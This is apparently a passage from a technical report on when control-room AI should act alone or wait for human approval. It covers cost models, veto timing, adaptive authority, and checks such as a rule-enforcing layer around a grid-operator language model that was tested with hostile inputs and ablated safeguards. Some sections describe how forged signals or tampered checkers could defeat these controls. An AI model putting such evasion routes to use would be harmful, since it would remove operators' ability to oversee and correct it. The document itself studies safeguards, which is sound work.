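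Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, did a similar calculation with real costs from an Israeli dairy. Sensors on 30 milk tanks signal when a tank is empty, and the control-room operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. Occasionally a sensor short-circuits and reports a full tank as empty. Flushing a full tank costs an average of 5,040 shekels in milk and detergent. The operator can climb up and check the tank first, but this takes 15 minutes and costs 750 shekels in lost production if the tank is empty.

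Only about one alert in 4,000 is false. This makes the alerts far more reliable than the operators' memory of whether a tank is empty, which they estimate is right nine times out of ten. Even when an operator believes the tank is full, the alert is right 99.8 per cent of the time. In that case, the expected cost is 11 shekels for flushing and 748 for checking, so Douer and colleagues conclude that the operator should always comply. Checking every tank would save money only if more than about 13 per cent of alerts were false.

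That conclusion depends on the damage being limited, which it usually is because production workers tend to notice green milk within about five minutes. If a false flush cost more than about 333,000 shekels, perhaps because contaminated cheese reached the shops, checking would be worthwhile whenever the operator was suspicious. The operator's incentives also differ from the dairy's, because ruining a tank of milk damages the operator's reputation, while a needless check mostly costs the company money.

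### Adding delay and automation bias

With human approval, an AI proposes an action and a person then decides whether to accept it. The approval may come too late, or the operator may accept a wrong proposal. Comparing the AI alone with the person alone leaves out both problems, so the extension below adds them. It is not a published or tested model, and its inputs are illustrative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
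|---|---|---|
| P | Chance that a fault signal is real | 0.5 |
| m | Chance that the AI misses a real fault | 0.02 |
| f | Chance that the AI responds to a false signal | 0.05 |
| r | Chance that the operator rejects a correct proposal | 0.02 |
| b | Chance that the operator approves a wrong proposal | 0.4 |
| q | Chance that approval comes too late | Varies |
| M | Cost of a missed fault | 100 |
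| W | Cost of a false action | 100 |

If the AI acts at once, the expected cost per signal is

P·m·M + (1 − P)·f·W

and if it waits for approval, the cost is

P·[1 − (1 − m)(1 − r)(1 − q)]·M + (1 − P)·f·b·W

When human approval is required, a real fault gets a response only if the AI detects it, the operator doesn't reject the proposal, and the approval arrives in time. The product of the three factors in round brackets is the probability that all three happen. A false action now requires mistakes by both the AI and the operator.

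In the example, acting at once costs 1 for missed faults and 2.5 for false actions, or 3.5 in total. Approval without delay costs 1.98 for missed faults and 1 for false actions, or 2.98 in total. The operator's check saves 0.52 per signal. Each percentage point of late approvals adds about 0.48, so the saving disappears once about 1.1 per cent of approvals come too late.

| Change to the example | Acting at once | Approval with no delay | Approval is cheaper if q is below |
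|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 2.98 | 1.1% |
| Operator catches every wrong proposal (b = 0) | 3.5 | 1.98 | 3.2% |
| Operator accepts most wrong proposals (b = 0.8) | 3.5 | 3.98 | Never |
| False action costs ten times as much (W = 1,000) | 26 | 11.98 | 29% |
| Missed fault costs ten times as much (M = 1,000) | 12.5 | 20.8 | Never |
| One signal in 11 is real | 4.7 | 2.2 | 29% |
| AI responds to fewer false signals (f = 0.02) | 2 | 2.38 | Never |

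The value of 0.4 for b is close to the 43 per cent of students who followed a wrong diagnosis in the first spacecraft experiment. If b rises above about 0.61, seeking approval leads to a greater loss than acting at once, even when approval is instantaneous.

The two formulas can be combined into one rule. Approval is cheaper if the share of correct proposals it loses, through rejection or delay, is less than

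(1 − P)·f·(1 − b)·W / [P·(1 − m)·M]

In the example this is 3.1 per cent, and mistaken rejections account for 2 of those 3.1 points. Two rows of the table have the same limit of 29 per cent because, under the rule, ten false signals for every real one affect the choice as much as a false action that costs ten times as much as a missed fault. Approval therefore suits alarms that are often false and switching that is dangerous, but it is a poor fit for a reliable signal of a fault that will destroy equipment.

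### How many minutes is that?

The time-reliability curve gives a rough conversion from q to minutes. On that curve, the chance that a crew has not yet diagnosed an event falls to 3.2 per cent after 15 minutes and to 1.1 per cent after about 20. In the basic example, approval is therefore worth having only if the fault leaves about 20 minutes for diagnosis, plus the time the switching takes. If the fault leaves 15 minutes for diagnosis, even an operator who catches every wrong proposal does only as well as an AI acting at once. When a false action does ten times as much harm, three to six minutes is enough. That range is wide because the curve has only two points below ten minutes, and the answer depends on how one joins them.

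Swain and Guttmann's uncertainty factor of 10 matters more. The 20 minutes become 30 if crews fail ten times as often as the curve suggests, and 10 if they fail a tenth as often. For cases within that range, the calculation can't show whether to wait or act without timings from the utility's own dispatchers.

The values of q and b are also linked. A dispatcher who accepts proposals without reading them will almost never be late but will approve nearly every wrong one, so a manager who pushes for faster approvals may lower q and raise b. A utility should therefore measure both in the same exercise, with the same people and time limit.

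The formula assumes that an action is useless once the deadline has passed, but many losses grow gradually. *Time-Critical Reasoning* (2013) handles these with the "expected cost of delayed action", which is the expected value of the best action taken now minus that of the best action taken later. Waiting is worthwhile if the information gained in the meantime is worth more than this difference.

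Suppose that after a feeder fault, 700 customers on healthy sections wait five minutes without power for a dispatcher to approve a switching plan, which adds 3,500 customer minutes of outage per fault. If one plan in 50 is wrong and the dispatcher catches 60 per cent of the wrong ones, approval prevents one wrong switching in about 83 faults. Preventing one error therefore adds about 290,000 customer minutes of outage, equivalent to 1,000 customers losing power for nearly five hours. A utility might well accept that much outage to avoid energising a line that has fallen into a garden, but probably not to avoid a switching error that nobody would notice.

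### A veto under the same deadline

Without a deadline, approval and veto can look like the same decision. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), which analyses systems that classify and engage targets, treats the person as choosing between engaging and aborting in both arrangements. The only difference is whether the person must act for the engagement to go ahead.

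With a deadline, the difference becomes large. Suppose the AI holds its action until the last safe moment, and the operator has until then to stop it. Running out of time then lets a wrong action through instead of blocking a correct one. The cost of a veto is

P·[1 − (1 − m)(1 − r)]·M + (1 − P)·f·[1 − (1 − b)(1 − q)]·W

If a fault leaves ten minutes for diagnosis, q is about 10 per cent. In the basic example, the loss is then 7.8 with approval, 3.5 with acting at once and 3.1 with the veto. The veto's advantage is small and depends on the dispatcher checking as carefully as one who has to press "accept". If the dispatcher stops only 40 per cent of wrong actions when there is time, the loss with the veto rises to 3.6, slightly more than with acting at once. The calculation also assumes that delaying the action does no harm, which is untrue if customers are without power in the meantime.

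A timed veto also had some advantage in a simulated nuclear emergency. *Adaptive Automation*, a book chapter by Inagaki (2003), describes a study by Inagaki, Furukawa and Niwa of the procedure for a ruptured steam generator tube, the same type of accident as at Palo Verde. They simulated approval, a timed veto, and a system that acts and then informs the operator, varying the reliability of the people and the automation. The timed veto had the shortest expected completion time, while acting and then informing put the least mental load on the operator. A utility would still have to decide how much extra mental load to accept for the time saved.

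### When authority should change hands

Whether the human or the automation should decide can also change during a single event. Inagaki's chapter models the decision to be made when an aircraft engine fails, or seems to fail, during the take-off run. The pilot should brake below a certain speed, called V1, and above it should continue the take-off and then make an emergency landing. The pilot has only a second or two to notice the alert, interpret it, decide and start braking. The model includes false alerts and pilots who misread the situation or hesitate, and it assigns penalties to wrong and late decisions.

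Inagaki proved that, under these assumptions, neither the pilot nor the computer should always decide. The pilot should have authority when the aircraft is well below V1. The computer should have it close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate. Between these speeds, who should decide depends on the situation. This fits the approval formula, because q is small while there is time to think and rises steeply as the aircraft approaches V1.

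A better display helps the pilot make the right decision. An "engine failure" message means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to interpret it under pressure. Inagaki's analysis suggested that if the pilot was always to keep authority, the display would have to show "go" or "abort" directly. But in experiments by Inagaki, Takae and Moray, people with the improved display still made less accurate decisions than people who shared authority with the computer.

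Inagaki (1995), in *Situation-Adaptive Responsibility Allocation for Human-Centered Automation*, had similarly concluded that it is unwise to insist on human control in every situation when supervising large, complex systems. The analysis allowed for operators who distrust a computer's warnings. The proofs hold only for the assumptions and costs they use, so they refute a universal rule in favour of human control but don't show that a particular control room should give it up.

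Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, compare a car that warns an inattentive driver with one that brakes by itself. For a warning to prevent an accident, the computer must recognise the danger and recognise that the driver isn't braking, and the driver must then respond in time. Automatic braking needs only the first two steps. If the computer recognises 95 per cent of dangers and 99 per cent of failures to brake, and drivers respond in time to 80 per cent of warnings, automatic braking prevents 94 per cent of accidents, while warnings prevent 75 per cent.

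Automatic braking cannot do worse on this measure, because the warning has an extra step that can fail. False signals make the comparison less one-sided. Both systems respond wrongly at the same rate, and a needless stop could cause a rear-end collision. The model omits commission errors, in which a driver brakes because of a false warning, so it makes warnings look safer than they are. It also assumes that the computer's two judgements fail independently. On a grid, a single bad voltage reading could corrupt both the AI's fault diagnosis and its check on whether the operator's response is working.

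### Choosing signal by signal

A utility can choose a different arrangement for each signal. In *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025), the automation estimates the probability that each case in a batch is real. It then compares the expected loss if it decides the case with the expected loss if it refers the case to a person, whose error rates depend on how many cases they receive.

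Suppose an AI is 97 per cent sure that a fault is real, and either mistake causes a loss of 100. Acting has an expected loss of 3. Referring the case to an operator who misses 10 per cent of real faults and acts on 5 per cent of false signals has an expected loss of 9.9, so the AI should act. If the AI is only 60 per cent sure, the expected loss is 40 from acting and 8 from referring, so it should refer the case. But if the operator is so overloaded that they miss half of real faults and act on 30 per cent of false signals, the expected loss from referring rises to 42, and the AI should act even when it is only 60 per cent sure.

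This is a strong argument against sending every proposal to the dispatcher during a major disturbance, but it depends on the AI's confidence being accurate. An AI that assigns 97 per cent confidence to its wrong diagnoses would handle those cases itself when a person should review them.

The AI's threshold should also depend on who acts on its output. In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) modelled a person and an automated monitor whose information partly overlaps. They showed that the pair's performance depends heavily on how the person responds to the monitor. They also showed that the best threshold for the pair differs from the one designers usually choose, which gives the monitor the best detection and false-alarm rates on its own.

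In the approval formula, the expected loss from a false proposal is only b·W because the operator may reject it, so the AI can propose actions more readily. But too many false proposals may make the operator reject correct ones, which raises r. A utility that moves from approval to full automation, as NSTAR did, should recalculate the threshold, because the setting that worked with a dispatcher may cause too many false actions without one.

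### A published risk analysis of a gas separator

*The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (Wen, 2023) analyses operators and automation at a vessel that separates gas from liquid and could explode if the pressure rose too high. The paper counts conventional control and shutdown systems as AI, so its results provide little evidence about learned controllers.

The first calculation used layer of protection analysis, with assumed failure probabilities of one in 100 for the control system, one in 10 for the operator's response to an alarm, and one in 100 each for the automatic and manual shutdowns. Multiplying the four gives an accident probability of one in 10 million.

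Wen then used a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes in which each event's probability depends on the events leading to it. The network included causes of human error such as fatigue, noise and poor training. The resulting accident probability was between 7.6 and 110 in a million, which is 76 to 1,100 times higher.

Such a network can represent how one failure makes another more likely, which simple multiplication ignores. But Wen also used much higher failure rates in the second calculation. The sensor alone fails 10.5 to 21.5 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for the whole control system in the first calculation. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap comes from dependence between failures. Many of the inputs came from expert judgement, and Wen accepts that the ranges are suitable only for comparisons.

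Wen also compares both results with a calculation that leaves people out, and concludes that human participation is a significant way to compensate for AI failures. The figure for the plant without people seems to rest on a mistake. The calculation uses 1.25 per cent as the chance that a pressure sensor with a rate of 500 failures per million hours will fail within a year, but that is its chance of surviving the year. The conclusion may still be right, but this comparison doesn't support it.

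Bye expects probabilistic risk analysis to remain the basis for judging nuclear safety when plants adopt AI, and thinks most modern methods for estimating human error can still be used. The methods do seem usable, because they start from what a person has to do. But handbook figures for unaided diagnosis don't give a value for b, and the approval formula is very sensitive to b.

### Errors that arrive together

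An expected-value calculation can miss the danger of many controllers making the same mistake at once. Suppose 40 sites on a grid each disconnect 50 MW in response to 5 per cent of false signals. If their errors are independent, an average of two sites disconnect and the grid loses 100 MW. If all 40 run the same model and receive the same signal, they all stay connected 95 per cent of the time and all disconnect the other 5 per cent, when the grid loses 2,000 MW. The average loss is still 100 MW. A calculation that adds up the harm from each site's mistakes would treat the two cases as equal, although the second could cause a disturbance like those from Virginia's data centres. The estimated harm from a false action therefore has to take into account what the other controllers are likely to do at the same moment.

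The AI and the person checking it can also make the same error. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) gives the example of a human reviewer and a second AI model that both rely on the same incorrect reference material. When a dispatcher and an AI read the same defective sensor, b may be close to 1, even if it averages 0.4 over all wrong proposals.

Forged signals also make the calculation unreliable. P and f are averages over the signals that a plant normally produces, but an attacker doesn't choose signals at random. Someone who knew which false readings the AI acts on could send only those, and f would be close to 1 for the attack. In the basic example, each forged signal would then cost 100 if the AI acted at once, and 40 under approval if the dispatcher had an independent source of information. If the attacker had also altered the dispatcher's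 screen, approval might prevent nothing. An attacker could also exploit the approval step by sending so many false signals that the dispatcher reached the real one too late.

### Unknown rates and rare disasters

Small errors in the inputs can reverse the answer. In the basic example, approval can be worthwhile only if the AI responds to more than about 3.3 per cent of false signals. Suppose a utility tests the AI on 100 false signals and it responds to five. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 2 per cent to about 11 per cent. Approval is never worthwhile at the low end of that range, but at the high end it is worthwhile even if nearly 5 per cent of approvals come too late. The utility should repeat the calculation across the range and collect more data if the answer changes.

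Rare disasters are even harder to account for, because no realistic amount of testing would reveal how often they happen. Suppose that a false action normally costs 100, but one in 1,000 sets off a cascade costing a million. The average cost of a false action is then about 1,100, and requiring approval is the better choice as long as no more than 32 per cent of approvals are late. If only one false action in 10,000 sets off a cascade, the average is about 200 and the limit on late approvals drops to 4 per cent. A utility would need around 30,000 false actions without a cascade to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was that low. Missed faults can also cause cascades, as in 2003, so the possibility of disaster isn't by itself a reason to wait.

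One response is to set a minimum standard for the worst situations, whatever their probability. Gan and Gan modelled organisations whose staff check work with the help of an automated checker that sometimes fails. The staff lose skill without practice. The organisations choose how much practice and training to pay for to minimise their total expected cost.

| Simulated result | Least informative checker | Most informative checker |
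|---|---|---|
| Errors missed on average over a long period | 15.0% | 8.8% |
| Errors missed while the checker is out of service | 23.0% | 41.3% |

The better checker lowers the expected cost, but the organisation that has it performs worse during an interruption because it judged practice not worth paying for. That choice still minimises the organisation's total expected cost, since the money saved on practice outweighs the expected cost of the extra errors during interruptions. These results come from a model with chosen inputs, so they show that this can happen, but not how often it does.

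Gan and Gan then required staff to be able to detect at least half of all errors whenever the checker was out of service. With the most informative checker, this raised the organisation's cost by about 15 per cent. With the two less informative checkers, the cost didn't change because staff were already skilled enough. An organisation can set this requirement without estimating how often interruptions happen, which it can seldom learn from its own history. A utility could adopt a similar rule for dispatchers who have to work without their AI, and test them on a mix of real and false faults.

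Staff could also meet the requirement by accepting more false alarms during an interruption. In the model, raising the false-alarm rate from 5 to 20 per cent increased detection at the start of an interruption from 21.5 to 50.6 per cent, without any extra training. For a grid, the value of this depends on what a false alarm leads to. Sending a crew to inspect a healthy line takes a few hours' work, whereas disconnecting the line during a heat wave could overload another line.

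## Which safeguards allow fast action and limit the damage of a wrong one?

A utility that can't estimate how often an AI controller will cause a disaster can still limit what the controller can do and how long a mistake lasts. Some safeguards work without a person and take milliseconds. Others involve a person in certain decisions, or remove the person when time runs short. Several safeguards fail at the same time if they depend on the same sensor as the AI.

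### Confinement, with an independent system behind it

Confinement restricts the AI to a fixed list of inputs it can read and commands it can issue, with a limit on each command. Separate software or hardware that the AI can't change has to enforce the limits.

A 1994 crash at Toulouse shows the danger of automatic action without a limit. *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005) describes a test flight of an Airbus 330 whose autopilot had planned its climb when both engines were running and the aircraft was rising at 6,000 feet a minute. The crew then cut one engine to idle to simulate a failure, so the aircraft could climb at only 2,000 feet a minute. The autopilot kept raising the nose to follow the original plan, and that mode had no limit on the nose angle. The angle had reached 31.6 degrees when the captain disconnected the autopilot, too late to recover.

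A limit cannot stop a command that is within range but wrong. Before a plane crash near Strasbourg in 1992, the pilot meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the computer was in another mode and interpreted the input as 3,300 feet a minute. Both were valid settings, so a range check would have accepted either.

General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor has a stricter form of confinement, according to a review of adaptive automation for the NRC. Its automatic controller can run normal operations but can't change a safety system, and prompts the operator to do so. It also returns the plant to manual control when it detects an abnormal condition. This keeps the controller out of situations it was not built for, but operators have to take over when the plant is hardest to run. In 1985 a Boeing 747's autopilot was compensating for a failed engine, and when the captain disconnected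 it, the aircraft rolled and dived from 41,000 feet to 9,500. A grid controller that hands back control should therefore show the dispatcher what it has been compensating for and how, such as which shunt reactors it has already used.

The failure rates of an AI and the safety system behind it can be multiplied only if the two fail independently. If the AI issues a dangerous command once in 100 faults and the safety system fails to stop one in 1,000 of those commands, a dangerous command gets through once in 100,000 faults. But if 5 per cent of the dangerous commands come from a bad sensor that the safety system also reads, and it therefore fails to stop them, one gets through about once in 2,000 faults.

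### Checking each command

In *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026) built an assistant for transmission operators, run by a language model under fixed rules. The operator types a question about a simulated copy of the Greek transmission grid, and the model chooses among nine permitted tools that look up data, run simulations or start forecasts.

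Separate software checks every request the model makes. It rejects any tool that is not on the list and any invalid setting, such as an impossible date, and it stops the model after five steps. Three of the tools need a person's approval, which covers one use with exactly the settings proposed and expires after five minutes. For any number in an answer, the model must insert a reference, and the software fills in the value from the data.

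Mylonas and colleagues ran 118 tasks, including 14 with hostile or corrupted inputs, several times on four language models. The rules held in all 1,416 runs. The researchers then switched off one check at a time with a single model.

| Check switched off | What got through |
|---|---|
| Validity of the settings | 18 of 36 malformed requests ran |
| List of permitted tools | All 9 attempts to use another tool, which then failed only because no such tool existed |
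| Human approval | All 45 requests that needed approval ran without it |
| Limit of five steps | 33 of 78 runs exceeded it, one of them with 14 steps |

The checks took 12 to 16 milliseconds per request, while the language model took nearly two seconds. This is good evidence that simple software can enforce a list of rules on a language model with almost no delay. But the tests rested on the assumption that nobody could tamper with the checking software.

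The assistant sometimes made mistakes while following the rules. In 11 of 310 runs on ordinary questions, the model chose the wrong data or settings, such as the hour next to the one requested. In three other runs, the request named two power lines and the model proposed an action on only one. The software correctly held these proposals for approval, but an operator who approved one would have authorised the wrong action.

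No operators took part in the tests, and a script gave every approval. It approved only simulations and forecasts, so the assistant never switched a power line. Mylonas and colleagues plan a control-room simulation to test, among other things, whether operators notice when an answer uses the wrong data.

These checks cover only the form of a command. To check its effect on the grid, software can simulate the switching first and reject a plan that would overload a line or push a voltage out of range. In the Greek model, if a measurement is missing, the software reports the state of the grid as incomplete instead of entering a zero. If the calculation finds no solution, the software reports that the result is unavailable instead of reporting no violations. Otherwise, a controller could treat a failed simulation as a clean one and carry out a plan whose effect was never checked.

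A simulation's accuracy depends on its data. The Greek model divides the country's measured demand equally among its 20 loads, which may be adequate for testing an assistant but could hide a local overload. Simulation also takes time. In Vyas and Mercangöz's chemical plant, it slowed the AI's decisions considerably and prevented no more stops overall than fixed rules did.

### Acting alone only where someone can undo it

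A wrong action does less damage if it is reversed quickly. A wrong switching plan that cuts off 2,000 customers causes 2,000 customer-minutes of interruption if the software reconnects them after a minute, but 360,000 if a crew has to reconnect them by hand three hours later. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that existing rules for transferring control are based on the quality of the decision, the delay and the burden of coordination. It argues that for modern AI agents, these rules must also account for uncertainty about whether an action can be reversed and whether a person is available.

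A switching action can have permanent effects even when the switch itself is easy to move back. A dispatcher can reopen a breaker in seconds but can't undo an injury caused by a live line on the ground. Disconnecting a healthy line is usually harmless on a mild night, but on a hot afternoon it might start a cascade before anyone could reconnect the line. The utility has to judge each action by its possible consequences in the current state of the grid, not just by which switch it uses.

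One workable rule for a feeder would let the AI open switches and resupply sections that carried no fault current, but require approval before it energises any section that did. Customers beyond the damage would get power back at once. Those between the substation and the damage would wait for the dispatcher's approval, even though their section is usually healthy.

Undoing part of a coordinated action can be worse than letting all of it proceed. In 2002, the collision-avoidance systems on two aircraft over southern Germany issued coordinated instructions for one to climb and the other to descend. Both crews descended, and the aircraft collided. A dispatcher could make a similar mistake by cancelling the command that isolates a damaged section but not the one that closes the tie switch, which would then feed the damaged section from the neighbouring feeder. An "undo" control should therefore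 reverse or halt the whole sequence.

### Requiring measurements to agree

A controller can wait for a second sensor to confirm a fault. In the table, each sensor is assumed to report a fault in 1 per cent of checks where none exists, miss 1 per cent of real faults, and fail independently of the others.

| The AI acts if | False action | Missed fault |
|---|---|---|
| The only sensor reports a fault | 1% | 1% |
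| Either of two sensors does | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Both of two sensors do | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Any two of three sensors do | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Compared with using a single sensor, requiring two to agree nearly eliminates false actions but doubles missed faults. Adding a third sensor and acting when any two agree reduces both, so designers of industrial shutdown systems often use this two-out-of-three vote.

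A vote among instruments doesn't help when they share a flaw. At Palo Verde, all three radiation monitors were defective or badly set, so a vote would not have revealed the leak. Instruments that work in different ways are less likely to fail together. For example, a substation relay's estimate of the distance to a short circuit is a better check on a line sensor than a second sensor of the same model.

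Waiting for several readings to agree also delays action. If readings arrive every four seconds and the AI needs three in a row, it acts eight seconds later than if it acted on the first. That delay hardly matters for a line that will overheat in ten minutes, but it is too long for a relay. After the Blue Cut Fire, manufacturers recommended a very short delay of this kind for solar inverters, which filters out a brief distortion but not a sensor that is permanently wrong.

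### Passing authority to the machine when time runs short

Inagaki argues for situation-adaptive autonomy, in which authority over a decision can move between the person and the machine during an event. The machine may take an emergency action without a command if the operator approved that kind of action beforehand. Approving in advance gives the operator time to think, but the operator has to approve a type of action without seeing the particular case.

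On a transmission grid, an AI could immediately propose a remedy for an overloaded line, leave the decision to the dispatcher, and act only if the dispatcher hadn't answered by the last safe moment. The automatic system that keeps combat aircraft from hitting the ground works similarly. When a collision is imminent, it warns the pilot to pull up. If the pilot pulls up hard enough, the system doesn't intervene, and if the pilot doesn't respond, it takes control and flies the manoeuvre.

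The simplest trigger for the handover is an event such as a passed deadline. The machine could also take over when it measures that the operator is overloaded, or the operator could decide when to hand over. Inagaki's review of earlier experiments suggests a problem with leaving the decision to the operator. People who chose when to switch on automation could benefit less from it when their workload jumped, and tired people were less likely to switch it on. Very short cycles also disrupted performance in an experiment where control of a tracking task alternated between person and machine every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. A disturbance with dozens of alarms could produce such cycles unless control stays with either the operator or the machine until the event is over.

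A warning before the handover is useful only if people can respond to it. Inagaki, Furukawa and Itoh (2005), in *Human Interaction with Adaptive Automation*, considered a car whose cruise control can't brake hard enough with its ordinary brake when the car ahead stops suddenly. In one design, the car warns the driver and brakes hard by itself if the driver doesn't respond within two seconds. In another, it warns and brakes hard at the same time. Inagaki and colleagues place the second design at level 6.5 on the ten-point scale, between giving people a limited time to veto an action and informing them afterwards.

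In one model of automatic braking, a driver with complete faith in the system is assumed to take 2.7 to 3.3 seconds to brake, or to panic and do nothing useful. That driver cannot brake within the system's two-second wait, so the wait only delays braking, while a car at 36 kilometres an hour travels up to 20 metres. Likewise, if a grid's veto period is shorter than nearly every dispatcher's response time, it delays the action but almost never gives a dispatcher time to stop it.

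People may not trust automation that takes safety actions without letting them intervene. *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety* (Itoh, Inagaki and Moray, 1999) found that trust in such automation held steady when it was 100 per cent reliable, but people tended to lower their ratings when it was highly but not entirely reliable. Trust also fell when people disagreed with the automation and the automation was right. In 2000, the same researchers extended adaptive automation from aviation to fault management in process control.

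No grid controller will be perfectly reliable, so a utility should expect its dispatchers to lose some trust in the controller after its mistakes and even after some of its correct actions. People can also find a more effective system less acceptable. The NRC review describes a later driving experiment in which a system that overrode the driver's steering was the most effective at avoiding collisions, but drivers rated it less acceptable than a warning or a stiffer steering wheel.

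### A risk gate for nuclear control rooms

*NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) proposes an assistant that has less freedom to act when the risk of human error is higher. A neural network identifies the event from 33 plant measurements, and other software maps the written procedure onto the control screens. A simulated operator then estimates how long the steps will take, while a language model estimates the chance of a mistake from conditions such as time pressure. A final gate combines the two estimates. The assistant may help with minor screen navigation when the risk is low, but when the risk is high it can only suggest an action and explain the risk, and a person must approve the action.

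The gate works in nearly the reverse way to situation-adaptive autonomy. It requires human approval when it calculates that the operator is overloaded or likely to make a mistake, which is when that approval is least useful. This rule makes sense if a wrong action by the AI is the main danger and the plant can wait, but much less sense when waiting is dangerous. The language model's risk estimate can take up to 150 seconds, so the gate is too slow for many faults.

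The timing method may prove more useful than the gate. Following NRC guidance, Xiao and colleagues assume that response times in a control room have a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a spread of 0.28. If *m* is the median response time and *t* the time available, the chance that the operator is late is

P(late) = 1 − Φ(ln(t/m) / 0.28)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a dispatcher with a median of five minutes, about 5 per cent of responses would be late if the fault left eight minutes, half if it left five, and nearly 80 per cent if it left four. A utility could use such a curve to decide in advance which faults to leave to the dispatcher. The spread suits a well-practised action better than an unfamiliar diagnosis, for which Swain and Guttmann's curve has a much longer tail.

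Xiao and colleagues tested the design with three graduate students in nuclear science rather than licensed operators, though a later passage refers to six participants. The students followed shutdown procedures on a reactor simulator. Sessions of 20 to 40 minutes produced about three hours of data, which fits six people better than three. The researchers report that the estimated response times and workload agreed with what they recorded. They don't report how many unsafe recommendations the gate stopped or let through, so there is no evidence yet that it works as a safeguard.

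### Letting operators see the aid fail

One early failure made students in the spacecraft simulation more careful with the aid, and Inagaki and colleagues found a similar change in a driving experiment. Twenty students followed a car that sometimes braked hard. They drove three trials without a warning system, then seven in which an alert sounded correctly. On the next trial, the alert didn't sound.

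The students took an average of 1.62 seconds to brake on the last trial before they had the alert, 1.29 seconds on the seventh correct alert and 2.63 seconds when the alert was missing. For half of them, the alert was missing again on the next trial, and that group's average fell from 3.25 seconds the first time to 1.73 seconds the second. Before the failure, 15 of 27 recorded comments showed reliance on the alert, compared with 6 of 28 afterwards.

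Trust in the alert recovered within a few trials, and Inagaki and colleagues concluded that the extra vigilance would not last. They may be right, but they did not test this by withholding the alert again later, and in the spacecraft simulation the extra checking outlasted the loss of trust. Repeating the exercise every few months would be a reasonable precaution until someone tests how long the effect lasts in working operators.

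Simulator sessions should also include AI plans that are wrong but look right. An operator who has practised only for AI outages learns to work without the AI, but not to doubt a complete and plausible plan.

Giving operators some of the work may have a similar effect. In an experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, people detected an automatic engine monitor's failures about 66 per cent better after they had to monitor the engines by hand for a while. The NRC review calls the support for this approach quite limited, because this was the only study it found that tested how adaptive automation affects the management of failures.

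Better displays are another option. The same review reports that people detect failures more easily when the display makes the automation's behaviour obvious, but that many displays show too little about its goals and current activity. Inagaki wants the display to show what the automation intends to do, why, and the limits of its abilities.

This evidence concerns displays that show what the automation is doing, not AI explanations of its reasoning. An explanation based on a defective sensor's reading could make a wrong plan more convincing. Neither of the two 2026 designs measured whether explanations lead people to reject more wrong proposals. People can open contradictory readings without taking them in, as in the first spacecraft experiment, so showing the conflict on the screen may help more than an explanation, for example "Line sensor: fault in section 3. Relay estimate: fault in section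 2."

### Releasing authority in stages

A utility can start with an AI that only advises, then let it act with human approval, and allow autonomous action last, much as NSTAR did with its switching software. Even an AI that only advises needs a minimum accuracy. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites work by Wickens and Dixon suggesting that people may do worse with an aid than without one if it is right less than about 70 to 75 per cent of the time. A controller that acts alone has to be far more accurate than that.

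Collecting enough evidence for the last stage could take years. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of plans are wrong takes about 300 representative faults without an error. At the average rate in the U.S. Department of Energy's five FLISR projects, about 53 operations a year, collecting them would take five to six years. Running the AI on recordings of past faults would provide more cases sooner, but the utility has to restart some or all of the count whenever it retrains the AI.

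Designers can also split a single task into stages. According to the NRC review, NuScale, an American company designing small reactors, planned to divide reactor start-up into automatic sequences, with a checkpoint after each where operators verify that it worked before starting the next. The automation can move quickly between checkpoints, and a mistake carries over into the next sequence only if the operators miss it. The automation also recommends changes to the concentration of boron, which absorbs neutrons and slows the reaction, and operators can accept, modify or reject each change. NuScale also planned to have operators occasionally do some automated tasks by hand to keep up their skills.

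Even with a good record, the AI should not be able to widen its own authority. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* makes this point about AI agents that can model how their behaviour affects what people delegate to them later. The utility should decide each promotion and set out beforehand which errors would send the AI back a stage.

### One switching decision

In the feeder example, a defective sensor leads the AI to conclude that the fault is in section 3, so it plans to restore power to section 2, where the branch actually is. The table compares this error with two others that are possible on the same feeder when the AI locates the fault correctly.

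| Safeguard | Wrong location because of the sensor | Neighbouring feeder can't carry section 3 | Dispatcher doesn't answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confinement, with relays behind it | Line is live briefly until the relay trips | Relay may disconnect the neighbouring feeder | No help |
| Simulation before switching | No help, because it assumes the same fault location | Stops the plan if the load data are right | No help |
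| Approval to energise sections that carried fault current | Holds the plan, but the dispatcher must notice the error | No help, because section 3 carried none | Section 3 gets power, section 1 waits |
| Agreement with the relay's distance estimate | Stops the plan if the estimate clearly points to section 2 | No help | No help |
| AI acts at a deadline | Lets the error through unless the dispatcher objects | Lets the error through unless the dispatcher objects | Restores power at the deadline |
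| Practice with failures and a display of conflicting evidence | Dispatcher is more likely to notice | Helps only if the display shows the load | No help |

The simulation and the distance estimate prevent different errors, and both can run in seconds. A utility could let the AI restore power by itself when a plan passes both checks, and send all other plans to the dispatcher. But the relay's estimate is approximate, so if the branch has fallen close to the switch between sections 2 and 3, the two instruments can't show which section it is in, and someone has to go and look.

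If the dispatcher doesn't answer, the AI can't both meet the deadline and wait for approval. On this feeder, it should leave the possibly damaged section without power. On an overloaded transmission line, where doing nothing is dangerous, it should carry out the remedy operators approved in advance.

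## Who should hold final authority, and what do the rules require?

If an AI carries out a remedy because the dispatcher hasn't answered, it has in effect made the final decision, even if operators approved that kind of action beforehand. Some engineers object to this on principle, regardless of error rates. As of December 2026, the main laws and guidance don't forbid it outright, but they call for human supervision, which can work only if the fault leaves time for it.

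### Must a person always be able to overrule the machine?

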